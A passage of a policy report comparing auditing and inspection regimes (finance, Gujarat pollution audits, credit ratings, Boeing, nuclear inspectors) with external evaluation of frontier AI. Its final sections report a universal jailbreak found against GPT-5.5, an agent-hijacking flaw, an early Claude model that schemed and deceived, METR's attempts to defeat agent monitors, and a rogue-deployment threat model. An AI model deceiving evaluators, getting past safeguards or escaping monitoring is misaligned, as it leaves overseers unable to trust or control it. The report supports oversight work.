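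Penalties for auditors can still be small. Scholl notes that the accountants of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, paid a fine of $745,000. Governments also hesitate to destroy a large accounting firm, because with Andersen gone only the "Big Four" remain: Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC). An auditor that knows it is too important to close has less reason to fear being caught doing poor work. AI auditing could soon have the same problem, since only a few organisations can examine a frontier model.

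### Do audits help?

Lenders seem to value audits. Michael Minnis (2011), in *The Value of Financial Statement Verification in Debt Financing*, studied private American companies, which could choose whether to have an audit. Those with audited accounts paid interest rates about 0.7 percentage points lower, a saving of roughly $70,000 a year on a $10 million loan. Lenders also gave audited figures more weight when they set the rate. Minnis controlled for observable differences between the companies, but part of the gap may still reflect that well-run companies are more likely to buy audits.

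There is also evidence that inspecting auditors makes them stricter. In *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) compared auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States, some in countries that allowed PCAOB inspections and others in countries that refused them. Auditors exposed to inspection gave more going-concern warnings and reported more serious weaknesses in their clients' controls, and their clients showed fewer signs of manipulating profits. The countries that refused inspectors may differ in other ways, and a warning isn't always correct, but the results fit the theory that auditors behave better when someone may check their work.

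Auditors look much less effective at finding fraud. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004, reading about 800 news articles per case to work out who first exposed the fraud.

| Who revealed the fraud | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Industry regulators | 13% |
| The media | 13% |
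| Auditors | 10% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 7% |

Several other groups, including financial analysts, account for the remaining cases. By the study's method, Enron's whistleblower was the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal*. The study can't count undiscovered frauds or frauds that auditors prevented, so it probably understates how much auditors contribute. It also supports DeAngelo's worry, since auditors who revealed a fraud were more likely to lose the client than those who didn't, and there was no significant evidence that they gained other clients.

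The auditors' share rose from 6 per cent to 24 per cent after the scandals at Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom. A new auditing standard had given auditors more responsibility for detecting fraud, and they had just watched one of their largest competitors collapse. The study can't separate the effects of these two changes, but auditors can find more when they have stronger reasons to look.

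In finance, employees revealed more frauds than auditors did because they often come across the evidence in their ordinary work. Among the whistleblowers who gave their names, 82 per cent said that they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had seen their duties change significantly as a result. Employees' record of revealing fraud is one reason to worry about OpenAI's restrictions on which employees Apollo may talk to.

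### How much fraud nobody finds

Andersen's collapse gave researchers a way to estimate how much fraud stays hidden. About a fifth of large listed American companies used Andersen in 2001, and all of them suddenly had to find a new auditor. The new auditors, journalists and investors all had good reason to be suspicious of these companies.

In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) compared Andersen's former clients with other companies. They counted only frauds that began before the end of November 2001, when the companies didn't yet expect extra scrutiny and so couldn't have been deterred by it. If fraud was equally common in both groups, normal scrutiny would have missed any extra frauds found among Andersen's former clients.

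For example, suppose that frauds come to light at three in every 100 of Andersen's former clients and at one in every 100 other companies. Normal scrutiny then catches at most a third of the frauds. It may catch fewer, because even the extra scrutiny won't have found everything:

share normally caught ≤ rate revealed under normal scrutiny ÷ rate revealed under extra scrutiny

The actual best estimate was also about a third, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 24 to 45 per cent. The figure was 29 per cent for frauds that auditors revealed directly or indirectly. On this basis, Dyck and colleagues estimate that about 10 per cent of large listed companies commit securities fraud in an average year. They use "fraud" loosely, since nearly all such cases settle before a court decides whether anyone meant to deceive.

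The result depends on the assumption that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies. If they were more dishonest, normal scrutiny catches more than a third of frauds. Dyck and colleagues cite earlier research that found Andersen's audits were about as good as its competitors', which makes the assumption reasonable despite the firm's reputation.

A system that misses two-thirds of frauds may still be worth having. Dyck and colleagues estimate that fraud cost $254 billion in 2004 and that complying with Sarbanes-Oxley costs about $20 billion a year. The act would pay for itself if it stopped only one in ten frauds from starting. But this reasoning works because a typical fraud destroys part of one company's value, and it would be much less comforting if a single missed case could kill many people.

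### The auditors' own results

The PCAOB publishes how often its inspectors find an audit seriously deficient, meaning the auditor signed its opinion without enough evidence. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) gives these rates for the six largest firms.

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
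| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| Big Four together | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

Across all the firms it inspected, the PCAOB reported a deficiency rate of 46 per cent in 2023 and expected 39 per cent for 2024. Audits of brokers were worse, with inspectors finding faults in 66 per cent of those they examined in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

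Inspectors mostly choose audits that seem risky, so the average audit is probably better than the ones behind these figures. A deficiency also doesn't necessarily mean that the company's accounts are wrong, as the PCAOB (2026) explains in its report on Deloitte. The auditor may have reached the right conclusion without doing enough work to support it. Even so, if trained auditors with settled standards and a regulator fall short this often, AI evaluators, whose files nobody inspects, probably do too.

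The Big Four's sudden improvement in 2025 is hard to interpret. EY attributes its result to investing $1 billion in technology and staff. *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), a post on Columbia Law School's corporate law blog, CLS Blue Sky Blog, casts doubt on the improvement. If the earlier trend had continued, the combined rate would have been 14 to 17 per cent instead of 8. The post puts the odds that chance alone explains the fall from 2024 at 1 in 14,000.

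That calculation can't distinguish better audits from softer inspections. The post's author finds it suspicious that the board dated the four reports over nine weeks, when the previous year's four all had the same date. The post suggests that firms may have persuaded the board or the SEC, the markets regulator that oversees the board, to remove some findings. The author admits this is speculation, and the law keeps the relevant discussions secret.

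### The regulator under pressure

The suspicion exists partly because of what has happened to the PCAOB. In 2025 the House passed a bill that would have abolished it, but the Senate removed that provision. The SEC (2026) then approved a budget of $362.1 million for 2026, 9.4 per cent less than the year before. In November the board approved a further cut, to $350 million for 2027, which still needed the SEC's approval (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*).

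In January 2026 the SEC named a new PCAOB chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, and three new members, and kept only one member of the old board (SEC, 2026). Logothetis had retired from EY in 2019 after forty years there. Experience like his is useful to a regulator, but it also creates a conflict of interest when the board judges EY. The CLS Blue Sky Blog post suggests that Congress ask whether former Big Four staff stayed out of decisions about their old firms. In August the board was also planning to close its office for investors' interests, according to *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (Cohn, 2026).

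Vien reports in *PCAOB approves modernized inspections* that Logothetis wants inspectors to spend less time on individual audits and more on each firm's system of quality control. This could be an improvement, because a good system can prevent many mistakes, but inspectors who read fewer files will have less direct evidence that the system works. In June the board also proposed dropping a requirement that the largest firms hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality control, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*.

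The board still enforces its rules. In November 2026 it carried out the largest mass cancellation of audit firms' registrations in its history, according to CPA Practice Advisor (2026). *What PCAOB Division Reorganization Means For Enforcement* (Ceresney, June and Flinn, 2026) reports that the board also reorganised its enforcement staff into five units, one of them named the Super Intelligence Unit. It is too early to tell whether the changes will make auditors more or less careful. But they show that an audit regulator can lose money, staff and independence when the government changes, and anyone designing a similar body for AI would have to plan for that.

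### What carries over to AI

The lessons about incentives apply fairly well to AI. An AI auditor shouldn't sell other services to the developer it audits, and the managers whose work it reviews shouldn't choose it. Somebody should also inspect the auditor's work. None of this requires new science, and developers could adopt much of it voluntarily. Anthropic's choice of Accenture, its business partner, is the kind of arrangement that Sarbanes-Oxley was meant to discourage.

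The methods carry over less well, because financial auditors can rely on double-entry bookkeeping. If a company sells goods for $100 on credit, it records $100 of revenue and $100 that the customer owes. To invent the sale, it also has to invent the debt, which an auditor can check by writing to the customer. Wirecard's fraud lasted as long as it did partly because EY didn't make such checks properly. A developer's records of AI tests have no such second entry. If a developer deletes a bad result, no customer or bank holds a matching record. Computing logs might show that the test took place, but not its result.

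Financial auditors also work with standards that the profession has revised over many decades, often after a scandal showed what was missing. AI evaluators don't yet agree on how to score a model that cheats. They could adopt the form of a financial audit, including its short formal opinion, long before they have standards to support it. That would widen the expectation gap, because readers would assume that the familiar-looking opinion meant as much as a financial auditor's.

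Finally, thousands of listed companies publish accounts every year. This let Minnis compare borrowers, Lamoreaux compare auditors, and Dyck and colleagues estimate how much fraud goes undetected. With half a dozen frontier developers and only a few deep assessments, nobody can make a similar estimate for AI. Developers could partly make up for this by training hidden faults into test models and counting how many the auditors find, though real faults might be harder to detect than planted ones.

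## Evidence from other inspection industries

Auditors would probably be more honest if their clients didn't choose and pay them, but financial auditing offers little direct evidence for this, because almost every company chooses its own auditor. Other industries have tried different arrangements. The most rigorous test involved pollution auditors in Gujarat, India.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

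Since 1996, factories in Gujarat that could cause a lot of pollution have had to submit a yearly audit to the state's pollution regulator. Each factory hired an auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure pollutants in its wastewater and chimney smoke. No firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed a false report could lose its licence. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported.

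*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 of these factories. The researchers chose about half at random, randomly assigned each one an auditor, and paid the auditor 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers also tied auditors' pay to accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings best matched the engineers' earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

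Checking one reading in five is enough to make cheating risky. If the checks are independent, an auditor who falsifies ten readings has about an 11 per cent chance that none of them will be checked (0.8^10 ≈ 0.11).

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the engineers found that 59 per cent did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, low enough to pass without looking suspicious. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of readings falsely showed that a factory was within the limit. The new system reduced such false reports by about 80 per cent.

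Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at factories in the new system than at factories in the old one. This is strong evidence that the old system's incentives caused much of the false reporting, since a firm's skill and character don't change from one factory to the next.

The factories in the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely the readings vary. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of this difference, and the estimate falls to 0.11 if the top 1 per cent of readings are capped. Nearly all the improvement came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed.

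Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator punished factories. It threatened closure or cut off the electricity in fewer than 10 per cent of cases when a reading was less than one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70 per cent when a reading was over ten times the limit. Accurate audits therefore changed the behaviour of factories that were likely to be punished.

The experiment tested the new system as a package, so nobody knows how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy payments began, which suggests the payments helped, but the researchers didn't randomise that change. They also warn that the engineers might have started colluding with the auditors if the experiment had lasted longer. The regulator was convinced enough to adopt random assignment, fixed fees and repeat checks in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), a development-research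 funder that had supported the study.

An AI version could use the common fund that Koivula and Tlaie propose, assign evaluators to developers at random, and have another team repeat a fifth of the tests. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year where it takes a long time to learn how a client works, as it does with a frontier developer. The repeat checks would be harder to copy. Two engineers who measure the same chimney should get similar results, but AI evaluators have no agreed way to score a model that cheats. Until they settle such questions, a second team that gets a different result may not be able to tell whether the first team was dishonest or just used a different method.

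### Who pays for a credit rating

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. The borrower usually pays for the rating, although investors rely on it. Before the financial crisis of 2008, agencies gave their top rating, triple-A, to huge numbers of securities backed by risky mortgages. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that 83 per cent of the mortgage securities Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 were later downgraded. This was partly because the agencies, like many others, didn't expect house prices to fall so far, so we can't tell from the crisis how much the practice of borrowers paying for ratings was to blame.

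An earlier change in who paid for bond ratings gives a cleaner comparison. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, while Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors until July 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds between 1971 and 1978. Moody's gave higher ratings than S&P while only Moody's charged issuers. After S&P switched, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared.

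The average rise was about 20 per cent of a rating category, as if one bond in five had moved up a full category. It saved the issuer about $51,000 a year in interest at 1974 prices. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds that probably brought it higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating. That looks much more like favouritism than a correction of ratings that had been too strict.

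Making investors pay for credit ratings can introduce a different bias. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) summarises research in which the paying client's financial position influenced the ratings participants gave, although the bias was smaller when the rated company had sophisticated investors. AI evaluators who depend on donations could have a similar problem, because a donor who wants AI development to slow down may prefer an alarming report, just as a developer prefers a reassuring one.

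### Why more inspectors can mean laxer inspection

Many politicians and regulators thought that competition would improve credit ratings, since Moody's and S&P had long dominated the business. A third agency, Fitch, then grew from issuing less than a tenth of the ratings in a typical industry in 1997 to about a third by 2007. In *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) used differences in Fitch's growth across industries to study how Moody's and S&P responded.

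Where Fitch had a larger market share, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings, and investors could learn less from those ratings about a bond's risk. In one analysis, when Fitch's share was low, companies that S&P rated as risky were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated as safe. When Fitch's share was high, they were only 2.2 times as likely.

Fitch didn't choose its industries at random, so something else could have affected both its growth and the ratings. Becker and Milbourn found that Fitch's growth wasn't related to industry profits or demand for debt. They also found that companies' accounts predicted default just as well in industries where Fitch was strong, so those industries weren't harder to assess. This makes competition a plausible cause, though the evidence is weaker than a randomised trial.

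DeAngelo's argument about auditors' reputations also applies to rating agencies. Suppose a client is worth $2 million to an agency and has a 10 per cent chance of leaving over a harsh rating. Honesty then has an expected cost of $0.2 million. If a lenient rating has a 5 per cent chance of costing the agency $10 million in future business, its expected cost is $0.5 million, so the agency does better by being honest. Competition weakens this incentive because it makes it easier for clients to leave, and it may also reduce the future business that a good reputation brings.

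Now suppose a new competitor raises the client's chance of leaving to 50 per cent and reduces the future business at stake to $6 million. An honest rating then has an expected cost of $1 million, and a lenient one only $0.3 million. These numbers are invented to illustrate how competition can make a lenient rating profitable even if the agency's staff and methods stay the same. The problem is worse when mistakes take years to appear, as they do with bonds, because a lenient agency is less likely to be caught soon.

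Car inspections in New York State show the same pattern. Drivers choose a private garage to test their car's emissions. The state fixes the price, so garages can't attract drivers by charging less, but they can by passing cars that should fail. A garage that passes a car may also keep the owner's repair business, which can be worth thousands of dollars a year.

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 stations between 2007 and 2010. Owners whose cars failed were 11 per cent less likely to return to the same station the next year. One more competitor within 0.2 miles raised a station's pass rate by about 0.07 percentage points. Only about 7 per cent of cars failed, so roughly one in 100 cars that should have failed passed because of the extra competitor.

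Three patterns suggest that competition made stations more lenient, rather than that crowded neighbourhoods had cleaner cars or more skilful mechanics. Stations that tested only their owners' fleets, such as those run by cities and utilities, had no customers to lose, and they weren't more lenient when they had more stations nearby. Competition also had little effect on the results of luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch stations. It had a larger effect on older cars, whose results were easiest to manipulate. A mechanic can erase a car's stored fault codes, and the rules let older cars pass with more of their self-checks incomplete afterwards.

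New stations, which had few regular customers, were more likely than established ones to respond to competition by being lenient. Inspectors could be lenient to please their customers even though the state supervised the stations. In 2010 it carried out nearly 7,000 audits, some undercover, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109.

Competition can make inspection worse, even though it is good in most markets. It leads companies to give customers more of what they want, and the person who chooses the inspector often wants a pass. An AI developer has the same reason to prefer a lenient auditor. With more auditors, each would also have fewer other clients to lose if it were caught being lenient.

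Brundage and colleagues want the number of auditors to grow rapidly, but they also want standard contracts that would stop developers from shopping for a favourable auditor. The Gujarat experiment addressed this problem more directly. It had 42 audit firms in its first year, but factories under the new system couldn't choose between them. Having more AI auditors would be much less risky if someone other than the developer assigned them.

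### The dam at Brumadinho

An auditor may find the problem and still approve the project. On 25 January 2019, a dam holding back mining waste collapsed near the Brazilian town of Brumadinho and killed 270 people. The mine's owner, Vale, had hired TÜV SÜD, a German inspection company whose Brazilian subsidiary declared the dam stable in June and September 2018.

TÜV SÜD's engineers had calculated the dam's *factor of safety*, its strength divided by the load on it. A dam with a factor of 1.0 is about to fail. The engineers calculated 1.09 for a sudden loss of strength in the wet waste, while specialists advising Vale had recommended at least 1.3. In May 2018 one of the engineers wrote to a colleague that the dam would probably not pass, and that Vale would, as always, pressure them by asking whether they would sign.

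These documents show that TÜV SÜD's engineers knew about the low margin and discussed pressure from the client, but not that anyone at TÜV SÜD expected the dam to collapse. After the disaster, one of the engineers told police that he had felt under pressure to sign. In January 2020, Brazilian prosecutors charged 16 people with homicide, including five from TÜV SÜD, and alleged that Vale had replaced another firm that refused to certify the dam. TÜV SÜD has maintained that it isn't legally responsible because the declarations complied with Brazilian rules.

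Better access or more skilled engineers would not have solved this problem, because the engineers already had the important number. The auditor also had some power, because Brazil required mining companies to have regular declarations of stability and the regulator could embargo a dam without one. But this power made the signature more valuable to Vale, which still chose who would sign. An AI auditor whose refusal could stop a product launch would face similar pressure, so it becomes more important that the developer can't replace the auditor as the audit gains power.

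### Boeing's own inspectors

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to approve every new airliner, but it doesn't have enough engineers to check each part. It therefore lets employees of aircraft manufacturers do much of the checking on its behalf. Around 1,500 Boeing employees had this role, and an FAA office of about 45 people supervised them. Boeing paid the employees' salaries.

When Boeing developed the 737 MAX, it added software called MCAS that could push the plane's nose down automatically. The software relied on a single sensor that measured the angle of the wings to the oncoming air. During development, Boeing made MCAS much more powerful and allowed it to operate at lower speeds. In October 2018 a faulty sensor reading activated it on a Lion Air flight, and in March 2019 the same thing happened on an Ethiopian Airlines flight. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

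Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training about the change to MCAS. A jury later acquitted one of the pilots of fraud. The House transportation committee, which investigated the crashes, concluded that the FAA had delegated too much. It cited a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39 per cent of responding employees who acted for the FAA perceived undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

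Delegation has advantages, since Boeing's engineers understood the plane better than anyone at the FAA and could check work every day without waiting for an outsider. But the FAA relied largely on Boeing's descriptions of the plane, so even a careful review could miss a change that Boeing hadn't explained properly. Outside evaluators of AI are in a similar position when they rely on a developer's own scores, as METR did when it assessed whether GPT-5.6 Sol could automate AI research.

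The FAA had the legal power to ground the Boeing 737 MAX. After the first crash, its staff estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA told pilots how to respond to the fault but let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. It grounded them on 13 March 2019, three days after the second crash and after many other countries had already grounded them. Poor information explains why the FAA approved the design, but not why the planes were still flying in March.

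### Boilers and electrical goods

Some private inspectors have done better. In 1865 a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery, killing one person and injuring several others. Koivula and Tlaie describe how more than 20 entrepreneurs responded by founding what became the first TÜV, an association to inspect and insure boilers. TÜV SÜD, which certified the dam at Brumadinho, traces its history to this association, so the same inspection tradition has operated under very different incentives.

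In the United States, the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company started a similar business in 1866. Its inspectors examined a boiler before the company insured it and kept checking it afterwards. If an inspector missed a crack and the boiler exploded, Hartford had to pay for the damage. The owner still paid for the inspection through the premium, but Hartford would lose money by being too lenient.

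Insurance didn't make every boiler safe, because owners could go without it. In 1905 a boiler exploded at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. Massachusetts introduced detailed rules for boilers in 1907, and in 1915 American engineers published a national code that many states later wrote into law. Private insurers' inspectors often carried out the inspections the law required. Together, insurance and the law gave these inspectors clear criteria, a financial reason to find faults and legal support if an owner refused to make repairs.

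Underwriters Laboratories (UL), founded in Chicago in 1894, also began with funding from fire insurers, to test electrical equipment, which was then new and caused many fires. Manufacturers now pay UL to test their products and can choose a competing laboratory instead, much like in New York's emissions tests. Yet UL's mark has kept a good reputation for more than a century.

One reason may be that manufacturers have less to gain from a false pass. A car owner whose polluting car passes an emissions test saves money while other people breathe the fumes, but a company whose toaster passes and then starts fires may face lawsuits and a recall. Anyone can also buy the toaster and test it against the same published standard. UL inspects factories without warning and can withdraw its mark. American law requires an accredited laboratory to approve much of the electrical equipment used in workplaces,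 and the government supervises the accreditation.

The laboratories are much less useful when a product is too new to have a suitable standard. In 2015 shops sold large numbers of hoverboards, and some of their batteries caught fire. UL introduced a safety standard for them in early 2016, and the US Consumer Product Safety Commission told manufacturers and sellers to meet it. That July, companies recalled about 500,000 hoverboards. UL and the Commission could respond fairly quickly because the fires were visible, and each fire did limited damage. Waiting for failures would be far too dangerous a way for AI auditors to learn how to test whether a model helps with biological weapons, because a single failure could kill many people.

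### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The closest precedent for embedded evaluators is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which has stationed inspectors at nuclear power plants since the late 1970s. At least two normally work at each operating site. They walk through the plant, watch tests and repairs, read the operators' logs and attend meetings. NRC specialists also visit to examine subjects such as fire protection.

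Federal rules give the NRC's resident inspectors at nuclear plants "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees", subject to security and safety checks. The plant must provide an office and may not warn its staff that an inspector has arrived. OpenAI's promise to its evaluators sounds very similar, but a plant that restricted inspectors as OpenAI has restricted its evaluators would be breaking the law.

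The NRC also tries to stop its inspectors from becoming too friendly with the plant. They may not own shares in the companies they regulate, and they normally have to move to another site after seven years. The nuclear industry pays most of the NRC's costs through compulsory fees, but a plant can't choose its inspectors or refuse to pay because it dislikes a report. This works much like the central fund in Gujarat, and suggests that industry money is a smaller problem than letting a company decide who receives it.

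Resident inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) usually can't close a reactor on their own authority, but everyone at the plant knows that the inspectors' reports go to an agency that can. In March 1987, the NRC ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. The plant stayed closed for two years.

Neither constant presence nor this power guarantees success. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a hole the size of a football in the reactor's steel lid. Only a thin inner lining held back the high-pressure water. Resident inspectors had been on site for years while the hole grew. The company later admitted that employees had given the NRC false information about the lid's condition.

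Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) were worried about cracks in reactor lids, and in November 2001 they drafted an order to shut down the Davis-Besse nuclear plant for an inspection by the end of the year. The NRC then agreed to let it run until mid-February. The agency's inspector general concluded that a wish to limit the company's financial losses had strongly influenced this decision. The plant couldn't fire the inspectors, but its finances still affected the regulator's decision.

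No American commercial reactor has melted down since the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. This is a good record, but it is weaker evidence about inspection than it seems. About 100 reactors over more than 45 years add up to roughly 4,500 reactor-years. By the rule of three, a clean record of that length rules out only rates above about one meltdown per 1,500 reactor-years, or one every 15 years across 100 reactors. After 1979 the industry also improved control rooms, retrained operators and set up its own system of inspections by experts from other plants, so nobody can say how much of the record is due to the resident inspectors.

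### Inspection and the power behind it

The Gujarat experiment comes closest to separating the effect of inspection from the effect of the power to punish. The regulator could punish factories under both audit systems, but the old audits gave it little reliable evidence. Better audits reduced pollution without any new penalties, so inspection had its own effect. But only factories that faced severe penalties improved, and more accurate reports would probably have achieved very little without that threat.

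Boiler insurers and UL also had power, though much of it came from contracts and customers. An owner who ignored the inspector could lose insurance, and a manufacturer without UL's mark could lose sales. Their success still depended on honest inspection, because withdrawing insurance from safe boilers would not have prevented explosions. At Brumadinho and in the 737 MAX's approval, someone had the power to refuse, but the audited company had too much influence over the people who supplied the evidence.

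An inspection system can also recover from bad inspections if errors show up quickly, while they are still small. A faulty boiler or toaster tends to fail in an obvious way, but a bad bond rating can look fine for years, and a lenient emissions test may never be noticed unless someone repeats it. AI developers already get quick feedback about common faults that customers notice. But if an audit misses hidden misalignment or a rare, dangerous capability, the first clear sign could be the disaster the audit was meant to prevent.

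The table compares these arrangements with Transluce's pilot at OpenAI, whose terms are the best documented of the embedded assessments.

| Case | Who pays | Who chooses the inspector | What the inspector can stop | How quickly errors show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The factory | The factory | Nothing directly, but the regulator can close the factory | Perhaps never |
| Gujarat, new system | A central fund | Researchers, at random | Nothing directly, but the regulator can close the factory | Within weeks, if engineers repeat the reading |
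| Credit ratings | The bond issuer | The bond issuer | Nothing directly, but a low rating puts off many buyers | Often years |
| New York emissions tests | The car owner | The car owner | Legal use of the car, until it passes or gets a waiver | Perhaps never, unless the state audits the station |
| Brumadinho dam | Vale | Vale | Certification of the dam, which could lead to an embargo | Four months after the last declaration |
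| Boeing 737 MAX | Boeing | Boeing, under FAA supervision | Approval of the parts of the design they check | Within two years of the plane entering service |
| Boiler insurance | The boiler's owner, through the premium | The insurer | Insurance and, in many places, legal operation | Often quickly, through an explosion |
| UL product tests | The manufacturer | The manufacturer | Use of UL's mark | Often within months of large-scale sales |
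| Nuclear resident inspectors | The industry, through compulsory fees | The NRC | Nothing alone in most cases, but the NRC can shut the reactor | Possibly decades |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Transluce, with computing and workspace from OpenAI | OpenAI, by agreement with Transluce | Nothing | Unknown, and possibly only after serious harm |

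## What outside assessments have changed at AI companies

An outside assessment influences a developer if the assessor's finding leads it to make a different decision than it otherwise would have. A change made after a report isn't enough to show influence, because the company may already have known about the problem, or an accident may have forced it to act anyway. Judging a case requires knowing what the assessor found and with what access, what the company did next, and what else could explain it.

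The public record of these changes is incomplete. Developers fix some flaws without announcing it, much as companies correct their accounts before the auditor signs. They can also influence which findings are published. The contract terms printed in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) require assessors to get the company's written approval before publishing. As a result, much of the evidence that an assessor made a difference comes from the developer, which has a reason to look responsive.

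### Flaws that developers fixed

Government testers have the clearest record of influence. Brundage and colleagues cite problems that the British and American institutes found and developers fixed before release. In September 2025, OpenAI described a similar case, in which the American institute, CAISI, had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a system that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined the flaws with a trick that hijacks the agent could take over the session and impersonate the user about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

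CAISI very probably influenced OpenAI here. The finding was specific, the repair matched it, and OpenAI acted so quickly that other explanations are unlikely. The repair also took few resources. No company wants strangers to take over its customers' accounts, so CAISI only had to tell OpenAI about a problem it didn't know it had.

The British institute's spring 2026 test of GPT-5.5 had a less satisfying result. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute rated the model the most capable in the world on individual hacking tasks. It could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. OpenAI planned to release GPT-5.5 to the public and rely on safeguards to block dangerous requests. The institute's experts found a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards on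 many different requests, in six hours.

OpenAI said it dealt with the problem, and that its own outside testers confirmed the launch version blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak. The institute couldn't run the tests it needed to check that version. The institute's finding probably changed what OpenAI released, since OpenAI evidently hadn't fixed this vulnerability before. But the people best placed to look for further jailbreaks didn't get another six hours to do so. Transformer complained that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release.

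Outside assessors have also changed how a developer tests its models. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, its staff trained a copy for biological and hacking tasks to learn how dangerous the model could become if a criminal trained it further. Few outsiders have the equipment to repeat such an experiment, so OpenAI shared its methods and results with assessors over several weeks and asked for recommendations. OpenAI says their advice changed the final training process, and it published which recommendations it adopted and why it rejected the others.

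That list makes gpt-oss one of the best-documented cases, because readers can compare the advice with the response. The timing also mattered, because a developer can't recall a model once people have downloaded its weights. However, a better test changes the decision to release a model only if it produces a different result, and OpenAI released gpt-oss.

### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, then its most powerful model. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research had advised against deploying an early version. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes Apollo as saying that this version "schemes and deceives at such high rates that we advise against deploying this model".

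Anthropic did not release the early version that Apollo tested, and it printed Apollo's advice against releasing it in the model's system card, the safety report that accompanies a release. But Anthropic would probably have kept working on the model without that advice. Developers make many versions of a model during training and don't intend to release most of them, and Anthropic said that its own tests of the early version had shown much the same behaviour.

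Apollo didn't test the final version, and the decision that mattered was whether to release that version. Anthropic had hired Apollo to reduce the risk of blind spots in its own assessment, and a participant in the forum discussion found it strange not to hire it again for the final tests after such a warning. *Notes on Claude 4 system card*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a technical reason for a second test, which is that a large, obvious problem can hide subtler ones. If a model deceives people whenever its instructions push it towards a goal, testers may blame those instructions for behaviour that has another cause. Testing again after the developer has fixed the obvious problem could reveal any that remain.

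Anthropic wrote that its testing had informed its decision to release Opus 4 under stricter safeguards, the AI Safety Level 3 Standard. Those safeguards mainly address weapons and theft of the model, so their use doesn't show that Apollo's warning about deception had an effect. Apollo certainly changed the system card, from which customers and critics learned that an outside group had objected. Anthropic deserves credit for telling them.

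### METR's reviews and its warning in May 2026

In October 2025, METR reviewed Anthropic's first report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Opus 4 had already been on sale for five months, so the review came too late to affect its release. The review could still improve Anthropic's reasoning and show readers whether a critical outsider found it convincing. METR broadly accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low, so the company had little reason to change what it was doing.

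METR and Anthropic kept working together. METR's *Featured Research* lists a March 2026 review of the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6 and a May review of a section on automated AI research. In March, METR also published the results of its attempts to defeat the systems that monitor Anthropic's AI agents. Anthropic's staff may write the next report more carefully if they expect METR to read it, though nobody has measured this.

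METR then carried out a broader assessment for its first Frontier Risk Report, published on 19 May 2026. It got access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to confidential information about how the companies used them. It asked whether agents using these models could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running by themselves without human knowledge or permission.

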